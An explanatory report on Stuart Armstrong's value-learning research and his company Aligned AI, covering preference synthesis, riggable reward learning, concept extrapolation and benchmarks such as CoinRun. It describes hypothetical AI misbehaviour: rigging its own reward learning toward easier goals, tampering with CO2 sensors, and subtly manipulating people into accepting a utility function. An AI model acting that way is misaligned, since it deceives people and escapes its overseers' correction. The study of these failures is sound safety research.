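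Armstrong had not found a normalisation method with all the mathematical properties he wanted, but he thought several methods would be acceptable. He expected small changes in the synthesis to alter what the AI did without making it much worse. His example was a person torn equally between maximising total happiness and maximising average happiness. An AI that weighted the two theories 45 to 55 might build a very different future from one that weighted them 50 to 50. The person could hardly tell the two splits apart, so if one future was acceptable to them, the other should be too. This argument is plausible for the two jobs, which are both decent outcomes, but it is less reassuring when one option is terrible by a standard that the scores capture badly.

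### Identity, meta-preferences and disasters

Armstrong treated preferences about oneself separately. Wanting to understand black holes, for instance, is different from wanting somebody to understand them. He thought these identity preferences were more fragile, and that a plain sum might sacrifice one of them completely. Suppose someone wants to be honest and kind, and cares about both equally. One way of life scores 1 for honesty and 0 for kindness, and another scores 0.45 for each. A sum ranks the first higher, by 1 to 0.9. Armstrong suggested a smooth minimum, which gives a result close to the lowest score and so ranks the second higher.

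A person's meta-preferences can change these default rules. By default, the wish to be thin has no special priority over the wish for a slice of cake, but most people would want to give their long-term goals more weight. But a meta-preference does not automatically override other preferences. A vague desire to live up to some formal standard need not outweigh a strong love for a particular person. Some meta-preferences are about the synthesis itself. For example, a philosopher might want it to give more weight to higher-order preferences.

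Armstrong put the meta-preferences in order and allowed each one to affect only those below it, since otherwise a meta-preference could reinforce itself. For example, "I want a simple moral system" is itself a simple preference, so a rule that favoured simple preferences would strengthen the preference the rule came from. He left open the problem of how to handle preferences that refer to themselves.

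The synthesis would correct mistaken beliefs. If someone wants to date a particular person because they expect the relationship to bring happiness and respect, the AI would record the wishes for happiness and respect. If the relationship would bring neither, the AI would steer them away from it. The synthesis would not correct bad values, so an evil person would end up with an evil utility function. The agenda deals with only one person at a time. *Combining individual preference utility functions* discusses how to merge the utility functions of a whole population.

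The last step is to check for disasters. Preferences about pain, autonomy and personal growth might, if the AI extended them badly, add up to a reason to kill everyone. Armstrong expected a person's strong preference against killing everyone to prevent this, because the sum would include it too. He also wanted designers to test the synthesis in artificial environments and judge the result as a whole. Although the person's preferences are the only standard available, he thought their synthesis could still be a disaster, because some concerns lose their meaning when treated as one more weighted term. One example is the fear of a future that looks wonderful on inspection but is terrible to live in.

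### Why a utility function, and why construct it?

Armstrong knew that human preferences are very far from being a utility function, but he wanted one mainly because it would be stable. Someone with inconsistent preferences might swap a chocolate mousse for a cherry pie, the cherry pie for a maple pie, and the maple pie for the mousse again. Whether they keep going or notice the circle and stop, what they end up with depends on the order of the offers. Armstrong thought that people who gained more control over their own minds would want to remove such inconsistencies, and that it was safer to choose a good utility function deliberately than to drift into one. A utility function is also easier to transfer from a person to an AI than other kinds of goal, and it can be as complicated as necessary to capture what people value.

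The drawback is that a utility function must assign a value to every possible situation. Shah, who summarised the interview in his *Alignment Newsletter*, considered this the agenda's biggest challenge. Armstrong started from preferences about normal situations to avoid relying on people's views about strange ones, but the finished function must still rank the strange ones. A commenter on the agenda was convinced that alignment needs some formal process of synthesis but was unsure that the result should be a utility function.

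Armstrong called the result constructed because he did not assume that people already have a true utility function to be discovered. He argued that theories that posit one provide no workable way to find it. He aimed for an adequate function and distrusted elegant ones. He rejected the idea of letting a person revise their values until they were fully consistent, because very simple values can easily meet that standard. As an example, he imagined himself trying to become more compassionate in steps. He first comes to value insects as much as humans, then rocks as well, and finally he removes the humans because they damage mountains. Each version of him approves of the next, but the original Armstrong would be horrified by the result.

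He put the agenda's chance of leading to a safe AI at 10% or a little more, and the chance that some of its ideas would be very useful to other methods at 95%. He could see many gaps in the details but no large conceptual ones. He added that the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, who hoped to make major progress on AI in one summer, could have said the same about their plans.

### Objections

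Wei Dai, who writes about the philosophical side of alignment, objected to the claim that standard machine learning could extend partial preferences to every situation. Dai valued positive conscious experiences but could not tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having one. People try to settle such questions by doing philosophy, and Dai suggested working out what that involves so that an AI could learn to do it. Armstrong replied that the problem belonged to the grounding step, and agreed that machine learning could not yet solve it. Moving the problem to that step does not make it easier, because Armstrong's test for grounding works for rabbits only because researchers can see whether a rabbit is there, and they have no independent way to see whether a machine is conscious.

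Another commenter questioned Armstrong's argument that even a rough version of the utility function would avoid disasters. Armstrong had imagined an AI that ends all meaningful human contact because contact is sometimes painful. He argued that people can easily see this is not what they want, so a very intelligent AI would see it too. The commenter pointed out that if a separate program produces the utility function, the AI's intelligence cannot improve it. Armstrong explained that the AI would work out the function itself, from a definition of the ideal synthesis and some permitted ways of approximating it. His argument then makes sense, but only if the ideal synthesis captures what people care about. When the commenter asked how anyone could be confident of that, Armstrong pointed to the rest of the agenda, especially the checks for disasters, and said that more research was needed.

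Armstrong himself raised the objection that people would reject almost any account of what they really want, just because a machine gave it to them. He compared this to a self-referential statement, because in a sense the best synthesis would be the one nobody used. One possible answer was to let people help build and refine the function. He also suggested that, if the function was clearly safe, the AI might subtly manipulate people into accepting it. A commenter thought this would backfire, since people who discovered the manipulation would trust the AI less and resist it more. Armstrong was also unsure how to leave room for moral growth without letting a person's values drift at random.

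Charlie Steiner, who was sympathetic to the project, made a broader criticism in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* (2019). He compared the agenda to early image recognition, where researchers designed features by hand for years before larger models and more computing power did much better. This pattern is known as the bitter lesson, after an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. Steiner thought that the agenda had too many hand-designed parts, and that nobody yet understood the basic elements well enough to design with them.

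Steiner worried that an AI trained only to predict people would tend to model them in more detail than people use for themselves, and that values might not appear at that level. For example, someone who wants to be "healthy" might be happy to become a cyborg, but someone who wants particular organs to be in a certain state would not. Steiner also doubted that meta-preferences would improve the result, because people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if an AI acted on them.

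In the interview, Armstrong replied that the bitter lesson applies where researchers can measure success. They can check whether a program has recognised an image, but there is no correct utility function to compare with the AI's. More data cannot show that a synthesis has simplified someone's values too much, so people have to build in some protection against this. The reply justifies a few restrictions, such as a warning against simplicity, but it justifies the detailed procedure for separating, ordering and combining preferences less well. Armstrong later said he was willing to believe that the methods used to recognise pictures of cats might also learn how people model each other's minds, but that this would not help where people's preferences are undefined.

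### A learning process the AI cannot rig

The agenda assumed that an AI could learn someone's preferences without influencing them. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) works out what this requires when an AI learns its goal while pursuing it. Such an AI may be able to push the learning towards a goal that is easier to achieve.

The main example is a child who will become either a banker or a doctor. The child asks a parent which to become and adopts the first answer as their goal. Success is worth 10 to a child whose goal is to be a banker, but only 1 to a child whose goal is to be a doctor. A child who knows that their mother will say "banker" and their father will say "doctor" can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask first.

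Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process unriggable if the AI's policy cannot change the average of the reward functions it will learn. They call it uninfluenceable if it meets a stricter condition:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

Here h is everything the AI has done and seen, and the sum covers every possible world μ. The AI uses its experience only to work out which world it is in, and the world determines the probability of each reward function R. Assistance games meet this condition because nothing the assistant does can change θ.

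| What the child believes | Effect of choosing whom to ask | Learning process |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | None | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | None on average, but it matters when they disagree | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | It decides the career | Riggable |

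Making the process unriggable is not enough, because the AI may still gain by changing its goals. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an AI plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the two goals, so that it will want its own side to lose. White and black are still equally likely to be the side it wants to win, so the process is unriggable. But the AI will make the swap, because losing is much easier than winning.

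A riggable process can also make an AI waste reward. If the child loses 1 point for asking the mother, whatever the career, the child will still ask her, because 10 − 1 is more than the 1 point available to a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues proved that an AI with an unriggable process never accepts a result that is certain to be worse by every reward function it might learn. Any riggable process can lead to such a choice if someone suitably relabels its reward functions.

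The proposed solution is to base the goal on what would have happened without the AI's interference. An AI told to follow the instructions someone will put in an envelope in an hour can write them itself. But if it has to follow the instructions the person would have written had nobody switched the AI on, it gains nothing by writing its own.

Armstrong and colleagues tested this on a small grid where an agent could ask a parent, collect money as a banker or collect a stethoscope as a doctor. Every move carried a penalty of 0.1, and the father was closer than the mother. The standard agent adopted the first answer it heard. The counterfactual agent's goal was whatever the mother would have said, and the researchers treated this as the correct goal for both agents.

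| What the parents will say | Standard agent | Its correct reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, although it knows the answer | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Avoids asking and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Any combination, equally likely | Asks the father because he is closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, either equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

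In the second row, the standard agent knows what its parents would say, but until it asks them, its goal is an even mixture of the two careers. Taking the money is worth 4.9 by that measure, so the agent has a reason not to learn.

This solution requires designers to get most of the process right in advance, because Armstrong and colleagues accept that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. That conflicts with Armstrong's idea of overcoming people's resistance by letting them refine their utility function as they go. The agenda's short questions fit better, because the AI can define a person's preferences as the answers they would have given before it had influenced them. Someone still has to define what counts as asking and answering, though. Armstrong and colleagues noted that this could require solving the symbol grounding problem, which they left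 out of the paper.

### What remained unbuilt

Armstrong tried out the synthesis on a toy problem in October 2019. As Shah describes it, a robot had a jumble of preferences about how to classify two types of objects and put them in bins. When a reader of the agenda asked for open problems, Armstrong suggested making this toy model work better and more generally.

Nobody appears to have built the part Armstrong considered most important, a way to find a real person's partial preferences. He had suggested that people could write down what they were thinking while researchers recorded changes in their brains. The full synthesis would also need estimates of millions of judgements that the person had never made. Armstrong described version 0.9 of the agenda as a prerelease to refine before he published version 1. By 2022, when he spoke to the podcast AXRP, he had moved on to concept extrapolation.

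## What is concept extrapolation?

The 2019 agenda started from a person's preferences about familiar situations and needed a way to extend them to unfamiliar ones. Concept extrapolation makes this step a separate problem and broadens it to any concept or goal that an AI learned in a narrow setting. Armstrong considers it central to alignment because people state nearly all their goals in concepts that fit only the world they know.

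### Model splintering and value splintering

Model splintering happens when the concepts used to state a goal no longer fit, because the world has changed or the model of it has improved. One of Armstrong's examples on AXRP is mass before and after relativity. In Newton's physics, an object's mass is both a fixed property of the object and the ratio of its momentum to its speed, but in Einstein's physics these are different quantities. An object with a fixed mass of 1 kg moving at 60% of the speed of light has a momentum-to-speed ratio of 1.25 kg, so physicists had to decide which quantity to call mass.

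Concept extrapolation also applies to less dramatic changes. The podcast's summary gives the example of an AI that can tell whether a picture contains a hot dog and then sees an unfamiliar combination of sausage and bread. Armstrong places all such cases on a continuum from a car in a new colour, which is obviously still a car, to a new theory of physics.

*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of death. People once defined it as the heart stopping, which worked because anyone whose heart stopped also became permanently unresponsive. Then surgeons learned to stop a heart and restart it. A police AI with the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. The usual definition is now brain death, but a technology for repairing dead brains would force people to change it again.

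If the concept is part of a goal, the goal can splinter too, which Franklin and colleagues call value splintering. Suppose an AI has to reduce the carbon dioxide in the air, as measured by a network of sensors. Once it can tamper with the sensors, lowering the readings and reducing the carbon dioxide become two different goals. Value extrapolation means working out how the original goal should apply after such a split.

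### Lions in deserts and huskies in snow

The standard toy example is a set of training photos in which every lion is in a desert and every husky is in snow. A classifier that labels them all correctly may have learned to recognise either the animal or the background. Classifiers tend to learn the simplest difference, which here is probably the colour of the ground. Franklin and colleagues mention a real case in which a system meant to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays had learned to detect chest drains, which doctors use to treat the condition.

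In the table, a score of 1 means "lion" and 0 means "husky".

| Photo | Animal rule | Background rule | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion in desert (training) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Husky in snow (training) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lion in snow (new) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Husky in desert (new) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

All three rules fit the training photos perfectly, as does any other mixture whose weights add up to 1. *What is Aligned AI / Stuart Armstrong working on?* describes the plan of Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, as keeping the extensions that fit the training data and then picking a safe one. In practice this involves three steps:

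1. Generate several different rules that fit the training data.
2. Look for cases where they disagree, such as a lion in snow.
3. Ask a person which rule is right, or act in a way that is acceptable under all of them.

A human label for one image of a lion in snow would show whether to classify by animal or by background. A classifier that had learned only the background rule would label the lion a husky, with no conflicting rule to trigger a request for a human label.

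Armstrong thinks getting the right goal onto the AI's list of candidates is harder than choosing it from that list. For instance, an AI rewarded for videos of happy people might fill the universe with such videos. But "make real people happy" also fits its training data, and if the AI is already considering both goals, someone can just tell it which one they meant.

He regards asking a person as a stopgap for current systems, because the idea of a fair question can splinter too. His *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (2026) considers an AI that relies on uncoerced answers from well-informed people. Pointing a gun at someone is clearly coercion. But parents whose child was about to die would want the AI to tell them to act at once, without explaining, though they would not want it to let the danger develop so that it could put this pressure on them. The AI would already have to extend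 the concept of coercion correctly to ask fairly in every situation.

As a conservative alternative, Armstrong suggests adding the logarithms of the possible rewards, so that neglecting any of them greatly lowers the total. Suppose the AI gives a share v of its resources to making videos and the rest to making people happy, and assigns a 60% probability to the video goal.

- **Ordinary weighted sum.** 0.6v + 0.4(1 − v) is highest at v = 1, so the AI makes only videos.
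- **Sum of logarithms.** 0.6 log v + 0.4 log(1 − v) is highest at v = 0.6, so people get 40% of the resources.

The second result is much better, though the AI still wastes most of its resources on videos. Armstrong calls conservative combination a placeholder for a full method.

### The toy formalism

In the 2022 interview, Armstrong described a model of the world as a set of features and the probabilities that connect them. *Technical model refinement formalism* defines a model by its features F, the environments E in which it applies, and a probability distribution Q.

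His main example is gas in a container. In the old model, the features are pressure, volume, temperature and amount, and the ideal gas law connects them. It predicts that one mole of any gas in a one-litre container at 300 kelvin has a pressure of about 24.6 atmospheres. A newer model also includes the type of gas and uses the van der Waals equation, which predicts about 24.3 atmospheres for nitrogen and 22.1 for carbon dioxide.

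Armstrong compares the models using a translation, q, that turns a situation in the new model into one in the old model by leaving out the extra detail. If the predictions match after translation, the new model has only added detail. Here they differ, so the new model has also revealed an error, and the size of the difference shows how far apart the models are.

The same translation can be used for goals. If R is the old reward function, an extension R* has to satisfy

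R*(e) = R(q(e))

for every situation e that the old model covered. All the rules in the lion and husky table meet this condition, because it places no limits on the new photos. Armstrong considers a reward function splintered if at least two simple extensions roughly meet the condition but clearly disagree elsewhere. He leaves open what counts as simple. Without that word, every reward function would be splintered all the time, since "lions" and "lions except that one" would be equally good extensions.

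Armstrong built the formalism to check that a single framework could describe any change of model, and was unsure whether it was useful beyond that. The formalism is so general that he could easily construct cases where extrapolation succeeds and cases where it fails. Finding out which cases human values resemble would take experiments.

### Similar methods in machine learning

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) uses the same two stages for ambiguous training data, with cows on grass and camels on sand as one of its examples. It trains several classifiers on the same labelled images and pushes them to make statistically independent predictions on new, unlabelled images. A few extra labels then show which classifier to use.

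Independence is not always the right target. If 90% of the new photos still show lions in deserts or huskies in snow, the correct animal and background rules will agree 90% of the time. A method that requires independence will then push the classifiers away from both rules.

An AI can also learn from unlabelled images which distinctions matter. Armstrong described a task in which each image has two handwritten digits, one above the other, and both are zeros or both are ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a classifier could use any of hundreds of small curves. The AI can learn from an unlabelled image of a zero above a one that the two digits can vary separately, so it can ignore most of the other possible features.

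Bayesian methods also keep many hypotheses, but they need a prior that covers all of them from the start, which Armstrong called a bit of a cheat. Assistance games have the same requirement. In concept extrapolation, the AI would generate new hypotheses whenever its model of the world changed.

### What changed from the 2019 agenda

The agenda had described concepts such as "natural" as webs of connotations, which already contained the idea behind splintering. Armstrong still wanted to use meta-preferences to choose between extensions.

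But he gave up trying to finish the utility function in advance. The agenda's function had to rank every possible situation, while concept extrapolation only has to handle the next change of model, even if others will follow. The AI could also start from labelled examples of what people want, without first finding partial preferences in anyone's brain. However, people cannot inspect the complete result before the AI acts on it, so they would have to test each new extension for disasters, instead of testing the whole synthesis at the end as the agenda proposed.

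### Is there one right extension?

Armstrong said that physics usually offers one clear successor to an old concept, though physicists may have discarded others along the way. Temperature is an exception because it has two successors, which are a quantity defined by energy and entropy and the sensation of hot or cold. Moral concepts can be harder to extend. Human rights have spread fairly easily because it is usually obvious who is human. Some of the fiercest disputes are about embryos and fetuses, where it is less obvious.

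*Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* doubts that there is a single correct way to extend our moral practices to a question such as whether to use pigs in medical experiments. Different value systems give different answers, and even people who share a value system could reach different verdicts if they refined its concepts differently.

If there is no fact about what humans value in such cases, it is unclear what an AI should be trying to find. Armstrong agrees that human values have no true essence, but he thinks an adequate extension would be enough. One of his favourite examples is the extension of "all men are created equal" to votes for women. The result went against what the writers intended, yet he considers it a successful extension of their principle. One weakness of this example is that people today judge the change by values it helped to create. Armstrong accepts the general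 problem that what counts as extending a value well is itself a value judgement, which the AI will also have to extend.

Armstrong also argues that many disagreements leave room for compromise. Most people have no settled view of how many lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth, but hardly any plausible answer would lead to a world without art or a world without people. Compromise works less well when two extensions have opposite goals. He points out that human flourishing is easy to combine with a goal of making paperclips but not with a goal of causing suffering.

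### Too many extensions to search

Filan, the host of AXRP, raised a different objection based on the Bitcoin blockchain, a record of transactions that keeps getting longer. Suppose someone has always wanted a high bank balance. This fits the theory that they always will, but also the theory that they will want a low balance once the blockchain reaches a certain length. Every new block allows more theories like this.

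Armstrong replied that although the number of possible extensions keeps growing, the number of acceptable ones does not. Scientists have the same problem with induction, since no amount of data can prove that a law of nature will not reverse tomorrow. They ignore that possibility unless they have evidence for it.

Filan then asked why averaging a value with its opposite would not leave the AI indifferent. Armstrong answered that for every extension that suddenly reverses a value, another doubles it, so the strange cases tend to cancel out. They do not cancel exactly, because if the original value is 1, the reversed value (−1) and the doubled value (2) average 0.5. But if the unchanged value has a weight of 98% and the other two have 1% each, the overall average is 0.99. Armstrong's answer therefore works only if the AI already gives most of the weight to the unchanged value.

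Armstrong suggested two reasons why it would. Sudden reversals make a theory more complicated, though he did not want to rely much on this. People would also say that they do not want their values to reverse for no reason, and the AI could use this meta-preference as evidence. He acknowledged that this requires an assumption about how people's statements relate to their values.

These replies deal with absurd extensions, but the AI still has to find the good ones. Armstrong strongly believes, but has not proved, that an AI with a good model of the world could extrapolate from videos of happy people to real happy people fairly easily, because the videos fit human happiness far better than they fit stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. Unlabelled data could help, but only in situations that have already occurred, and a very capable AI could create many new ones.

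### Is extrapolation necessary for alignment?

In *General alignment plus human values, or alignment via human values?*, Armstrong argues that researchers cannot make an AI safe first and add human values later. He considers a powerful AI whose only task is to copy a strawberry without doing anything dangerous. Its work might slightly unbalance the Earth and alter the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Killing everyone would move much less mass. An AI therefore needs to know what people care about to tell which effects are large or dangerous, including in situations unlike any in its training.

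Shah agreed in the comments that a safe AI needs to know something about human values, but not that it needs to know all of them. Faced with a strange choice, it could explain the options and ask, as a good personal assistant would. Another commenter thought an AI would not need to be fully aligned to reliably avoid anything people would find even borderline unacceptable. Armstrong replied that an AI able to judge which trade-offs were acceptable would already know so much about human preferences that little would be left to define. The commenter disagreed, suggesting that an AI could learn from YouTube videos what people consider uncontroversial and avoid everything else, which would be far easier than learning one person's values in full.

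This exchange supports a weaker claim than Armstrong's. An assistant that asks questions or sticks to uncontroversial actions still has to extend concepts such as "informed" and "uncontroversial" to new situations, but it may not need to extend every human value. In 2026 Armstrong accepted that his arguments show a need for some generalisation but not for full value generalisation, his newer name for the goal. He still thinks safety methods without any generalisation are very limited. For example, an AI designed to be indifferent to its off switch would not try to stop anyone from pressing it, but it might melt the switch down to make a commemorative coin.

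Armstrong also considers concept extrapolation almost sufficient for alignment if the AI has some basic information about human values. He compares such an AI to Frodo in *The Lord of the Rings*, who can follow the instruction to throw the ring into Mount Doom. Nobody has to warn Frodo against renaming his house Mount Doom and throwing the ring into the fireplace.

An AI could understand the instruction perfectly and still not care about following it. Armstrong's *Value generalisation 2* (2026) acknowledges this and proposes building the ability to extend values into the AI's goals from the start. *Sharp left turn discourse* says no one has tested whether an AI's motivation to obey would survive repeated changes in its concepts and available options. If successful extrapolation means that the AI both finds a good extension and acts on it, the claim that extrapolation is sufficient is true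 almost by definition and does little to explain how to achieve it.

### Do language models already extend concepts as people do?

Modern language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, which may make the problem easier. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that this training plausibly gives models many human-like concepts, such as honesty and helpfulness, early in their development. A model that already has the human concept of a lion is unlikely to confuse lions with deserts.

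Armstrong thinks models are good at reasoning about concepts but bad at noticing when a description leaves out important ones. He tested this with the story of Diogenes, who mocked Plato's definition of a human as a featherless biped by holding up a plucked chicken. Armstrong's prompt described the chicken only as a small, pale and rather stupid "fellow". Anthropic's Claude 5 Fable noticed the resemblance to the story but still assumed the fellow was human. Armstrong admits the prompt was misleading, which was the point of the test. But one trick question to one model is weak evidence of a general failing, and many people might make the same assumption.

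*Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, examines the problem more broadly, covering how the training process and a model's built-in biases affect what it does in new settings. Researchers can score a model's answers about lions in snow because they know which animal is in the photo. As Armstrong points out, values have no such ground truth, so a test of value extrapolation has to rely on people's judgements, which are least reliable in the strange situations where the AI would most need to extrapolate.

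## What did the company Aligned AI build and sell?

Rebecca Gorman and Stuart Armstrong founded Aligned AI, a startup in Oxford, to turn concept extrapolation into products. Its main invention was an algorithm that finds several possible goals in the same training data. The company demonstrated its methods on pictures of faces and a simple video game, and later moved towards safety tools for chatbots.

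### Why a business?

Gorman met Armstrong at a talk he was giving. She told Fortune (2023) that he was arguing that an AI will misjudge what people want if it has only their behaviour to go on, which was also the subject of his paper with Mindermann. They did research together and then started the company. It was incorporated on 13 December 2021, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for ALIGNED AI LIMITED (13798390)*. The public launch followed in February 2022. EA Forum's *Aligned AI* describes the business as a benefit corporation, which usually means a company with a public purpose as well as a commercial one, but the Companies House entry lists it simply as a private limited company.

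The founders planned to start by selling alignment as a service for the limited AI systems of the time. They hoped their methods would then be in wide use before anyone built a much more powerful AI.

In March 2022, Armstrong held a public question session, *We're Aligned AI, AMA*, where one reader asked why Aligned AI was not a charity. Gorman answered that she used to ask Armstrong how alignment research would get into real systems, and he would say that DeepMind, OpenAI and similar companies would build it in. She would then ask, "But what about everybody else?", and they founded Aligned AI to answer that question. She also thought a company could attract talented people who would otherwise take a well-paid job elsewhere and donate some of their income.

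The same reader wondered why anyone would buy the product if no law required it. The founders compared it to the design software that engineers use for bridges and skyscrapers, which sells without regulation because engineers don't want what they build to fall down. Companies likewise want to avoid bad publicity and legal settlements. This gives them a good reason to pay for preventing failures that are expensive for them, but a weaker reason to pay for research on failures that only a far more capable AI could cause.

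### What else the public asked

Another reader asked how much solving only 10% of the problem would help. Armstrong expected it to bring more than 10% of the benefit, because progress on value extrapolation would also make other safety methods easier. He thought the work had already changed the aim of alignment from finding people's idealised values to constructing reasonable extensions of the values they already have.

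Some readers doubted that current values were the right starting point. One suggested that people who grow up with scarcity or abuse may learn to dominate others, and an AI might then reinforce those values. The founders replied that a value can outlast the conditions that produced it and still be worth keeping. Hospitality, for example, helps people trade in societies with little trust, but people also value it for its own sake. This reply explains why an AI should not discard every value with a bad origin, but not how it would recognise which values to discard.

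In the most searching question, a reader described an AI that people teach which arrangements of a room with a chessboard they prefer, and that then goes outside. There it will find far more than people can review and form concepts they do not understand, while they still believe they have taught it everything that matters. The founders replied that an AI which knows how easily values can go wrong will be much more cautious. The reader then asked how long such an AI should wait before acting, and whether it would need a list of every value people might hold. The session contains no answer to either question.

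The founders said that a rapid increase in AI capabilities could produce a superintelligence before their work was ready. Less interpretable algorithms could also make the work harder.

### HappyFaces

The company began with image classifiers. Armstrong told AXRP that images were not especially relevant to the problem, but that the theory had reached a point where he and his colleagues needed practical experience.

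Aligned AI introduced its first public test, HappyFaces, in 2022 in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. Each image shows a face with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written on it. In the labelled training images, every smiling face is marked "HAPPY" and every other face is marked "SAD", so expression and word go together, as the animals and backgrounds did in the lion and husky photos. A second set of images is unlabelled and includes some conflicts, such as a smiling face marked "SAD". The task is to produce two classifiers, one for expressions and one for words, without being told which unlabelled images contain a conflict. A single human label is then enough to choose between them.

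The test images contain equal numbers of all four combinations. If both classifiers learned only to read the words, one would be right every time and the other half the time, for an average of 75%, so only a score above 75% is evidence that the method has separated the two features.

The task gets harder as conflicts become rarer. When 10% of the unlabelled images contained a conflict, Aligned AI's method scored 92.5%, which is 70% of the way from 75% to a perfect score. It averaged 90.3% over conflict rates from 0% to 30%. The company compared it with the *Diversify and Disambiguate* method, which tends to work best when about half the images contain a conflict. Low rates are more realistic for a system that has just begun to encounter unfamiliar cases. The company's eventual aim was to detect the ambiguity from a single image.

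Aligned AI ran this comparison itself and had not yet published its own method. A commenter also questioned whether the benchmark tested anything new. A program could sort the unlabelled images into four groups, use the labelled images to identify two of the groups, and try both ways of assigning the other two. This would be a form of clustering, a familiar problem in machine learning. Another commenter mentioned Waterbirds, an existing image set in which land and water birds usually appear against matching backgrounds. Removing the exceptions from its training images would make an equally difficult test with more natural pictures.

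It was also easy to cheat by cropping each image so that one classifier saw only the face and the other only the word. The suggested rule was to ask people not to do this. The first commenter pointed out that a customer would want a safety product to use such knowledge of the images. Aligned AI agreed that companies should employ engineers who know their field, and said its product would help them by detecting when features in a system already in use unexpectedly stopped occurring together.

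A hackathon on ambiguous data, announced in January 2023, linked to the benchmark. The benchmark gives methods a lot of help because its designers chose two features that people find obvious. Armstrong acknowledged on AXRP that counting only two features was a human judgement.

### CoinRun

The next test used CoinRun, a simple platform game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding lava and monsters. If the coin is always at the right-hand end during training, "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward. Earlier researchers had found that agents trained this way often ignored the coin when it was somewhere else. This is called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

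Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tested the company's Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE) on this problem:

1. They trained an agent on levels with the coin at the right-hand end.
2. The agent explored 50 levels with the coin in random places. It moved mainly to the right, recorded what it saw in the first 50 steps, and received no reward.
3. ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training. It produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.
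4. A person looked at a typical high-scoring image for each candidate and chose the coin.
5. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on the new kind of level, using the chosen function as its reward.

A more cautious version skipped the human choice and maximised the average of the two functions. The researchers then tested the agents on 50,000 new levels:

| Agent | Levels where it got the coin | Points above the baseline |
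|---|---|---|
| Baseline, which moves right with random jumps | 55.50% | – |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| Cautious ACE agent | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE agent after one human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 |

The baseline does well because the coin is often in its path. Armstrong and colleagues call the last result a more than fourfold improvement, since 16.20 is over four times 3.63. The ACE agent collected about 21% more coins than the standard agent but still missed more than a quarter of all coins.

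The ACE agent's behaviour is further evidence that it had learned the right goal. In one level, both agents jump past the coin. The standard agent keeps jumping against the right-hand wall, while the ACE agent goes back. In another, the standard agent stays on the left, away from some monsters, but the ACE agent goes straight for a coin in front of them.

The abstract says ACE uses no new reward information in the new setting. This is true of the cautious version, but the best agent also needed a person to say which goal was right, which was the information missing from its training. The paper leaves automating that choice to later work.

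The comparison also does not separate the effect of the ACE agent's better goal from that of its extra practice on the new levels. That practice was only 0.05% as long as the standard agent's 200 million training steps, so it probably explains little of the difference. An agent that had practised equally long with the old goal would have shown how much the practice contributed. An agent trained on the true reward in the new levels would have shown how close 71.70% was to the best achievable score. There were enough test levels to keep sampling error small, but the paper gives only one score for each agent, and another training run might have produced a different one.

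Outside checks were limited. The scores differ from those in the original work on goal misgeneralisation, and one of its authors confirmed that the baselines differed but considered the new scoring reasonable. ACE is proprietary, and the paper does not describe it in enough detail for others to rebuild it. Kahn (2023) wrote in Fortune that the algorithm could overcome a common problem with AI systems "if it holds up in real-world testing". Armstrong told Kahn that he had seen good progress with half as many exploratory levels. The company wanted ACE to find the right goal the first time it encountered something new.

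### From coins to human values

When someone asked Armstrong in 2022 how anyone would know that value extrapolation had been solved, he listed several kinds of evidence. He wanted the method to succeed in cases people could test completely, such as an AI running a school well from a list of moral principles. He also wanted to see strong theoretical arguments about extreme situations, and to see determined attempts to break the method fail.

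CoinRun is a much easier test than the school. Its designers knew the right answer, and anyone could recognise it from a picture. If an AI had to choose between two ways of extending fairness to an unfamiliar society, a picture of each would seldom be enough. ACE could also explore 50 levels where mistakes did no harm, but an AI that could change the world permanently would need to resolve the ambiguity before it acted.

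The cautious agent's result is more relevant to ambitious value learning, because the agent improved without a person identifying the correct goal. But an agent in CoinRun can often collect the coin on its way to the right, so the game does not test how well averaging between goals works when they conflict.

### Products and later work

Gorman told Kahn that ACE could be useful in robotics and content moderation. A robot that had learned to pick up one cup in a simulator, for example, could learn to handle cups of other shapes in different lighting. By September 2023 the company had applied for a patent on ACE and raised $730,000 from angel investors at a valuation of $24 million.

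The podcast London Futurists mentions two other tools, faAIr and EquitAI, and EnSpire Oxford's *Rebecca Gorman, co-founder of Aligned AI* adds ClassifAI. EnSpire Oxford, a University of Oxford enterprise programme, says the company's methods became patents and products. There appears to be no public record of who bought the products or how much the company earned.

The company's later work was mostly about language models. *Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) presented a filter that screens requests to a language model for attempts to get around its safeguards. In August 2025, Aligned AI announced "AI Chaperones", a system for detecting and preventing parasocial relationships (one-sided emotional attachments) with chatbots. The founders had raised a related concern in a 2023 article, listed in the OECD's profile *Stuart Armstrong*, in which they and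 two colleagues called for the EU's AI Act to address systems that manipulate people's preferences.

These tools are closer to narrow value learning, since each deals with one kind of problem. The chaperone system is built on an existing large language model, so much of its ability to interpret human relationships presumably comes from that model's training rather than from a new method of extending concepts.

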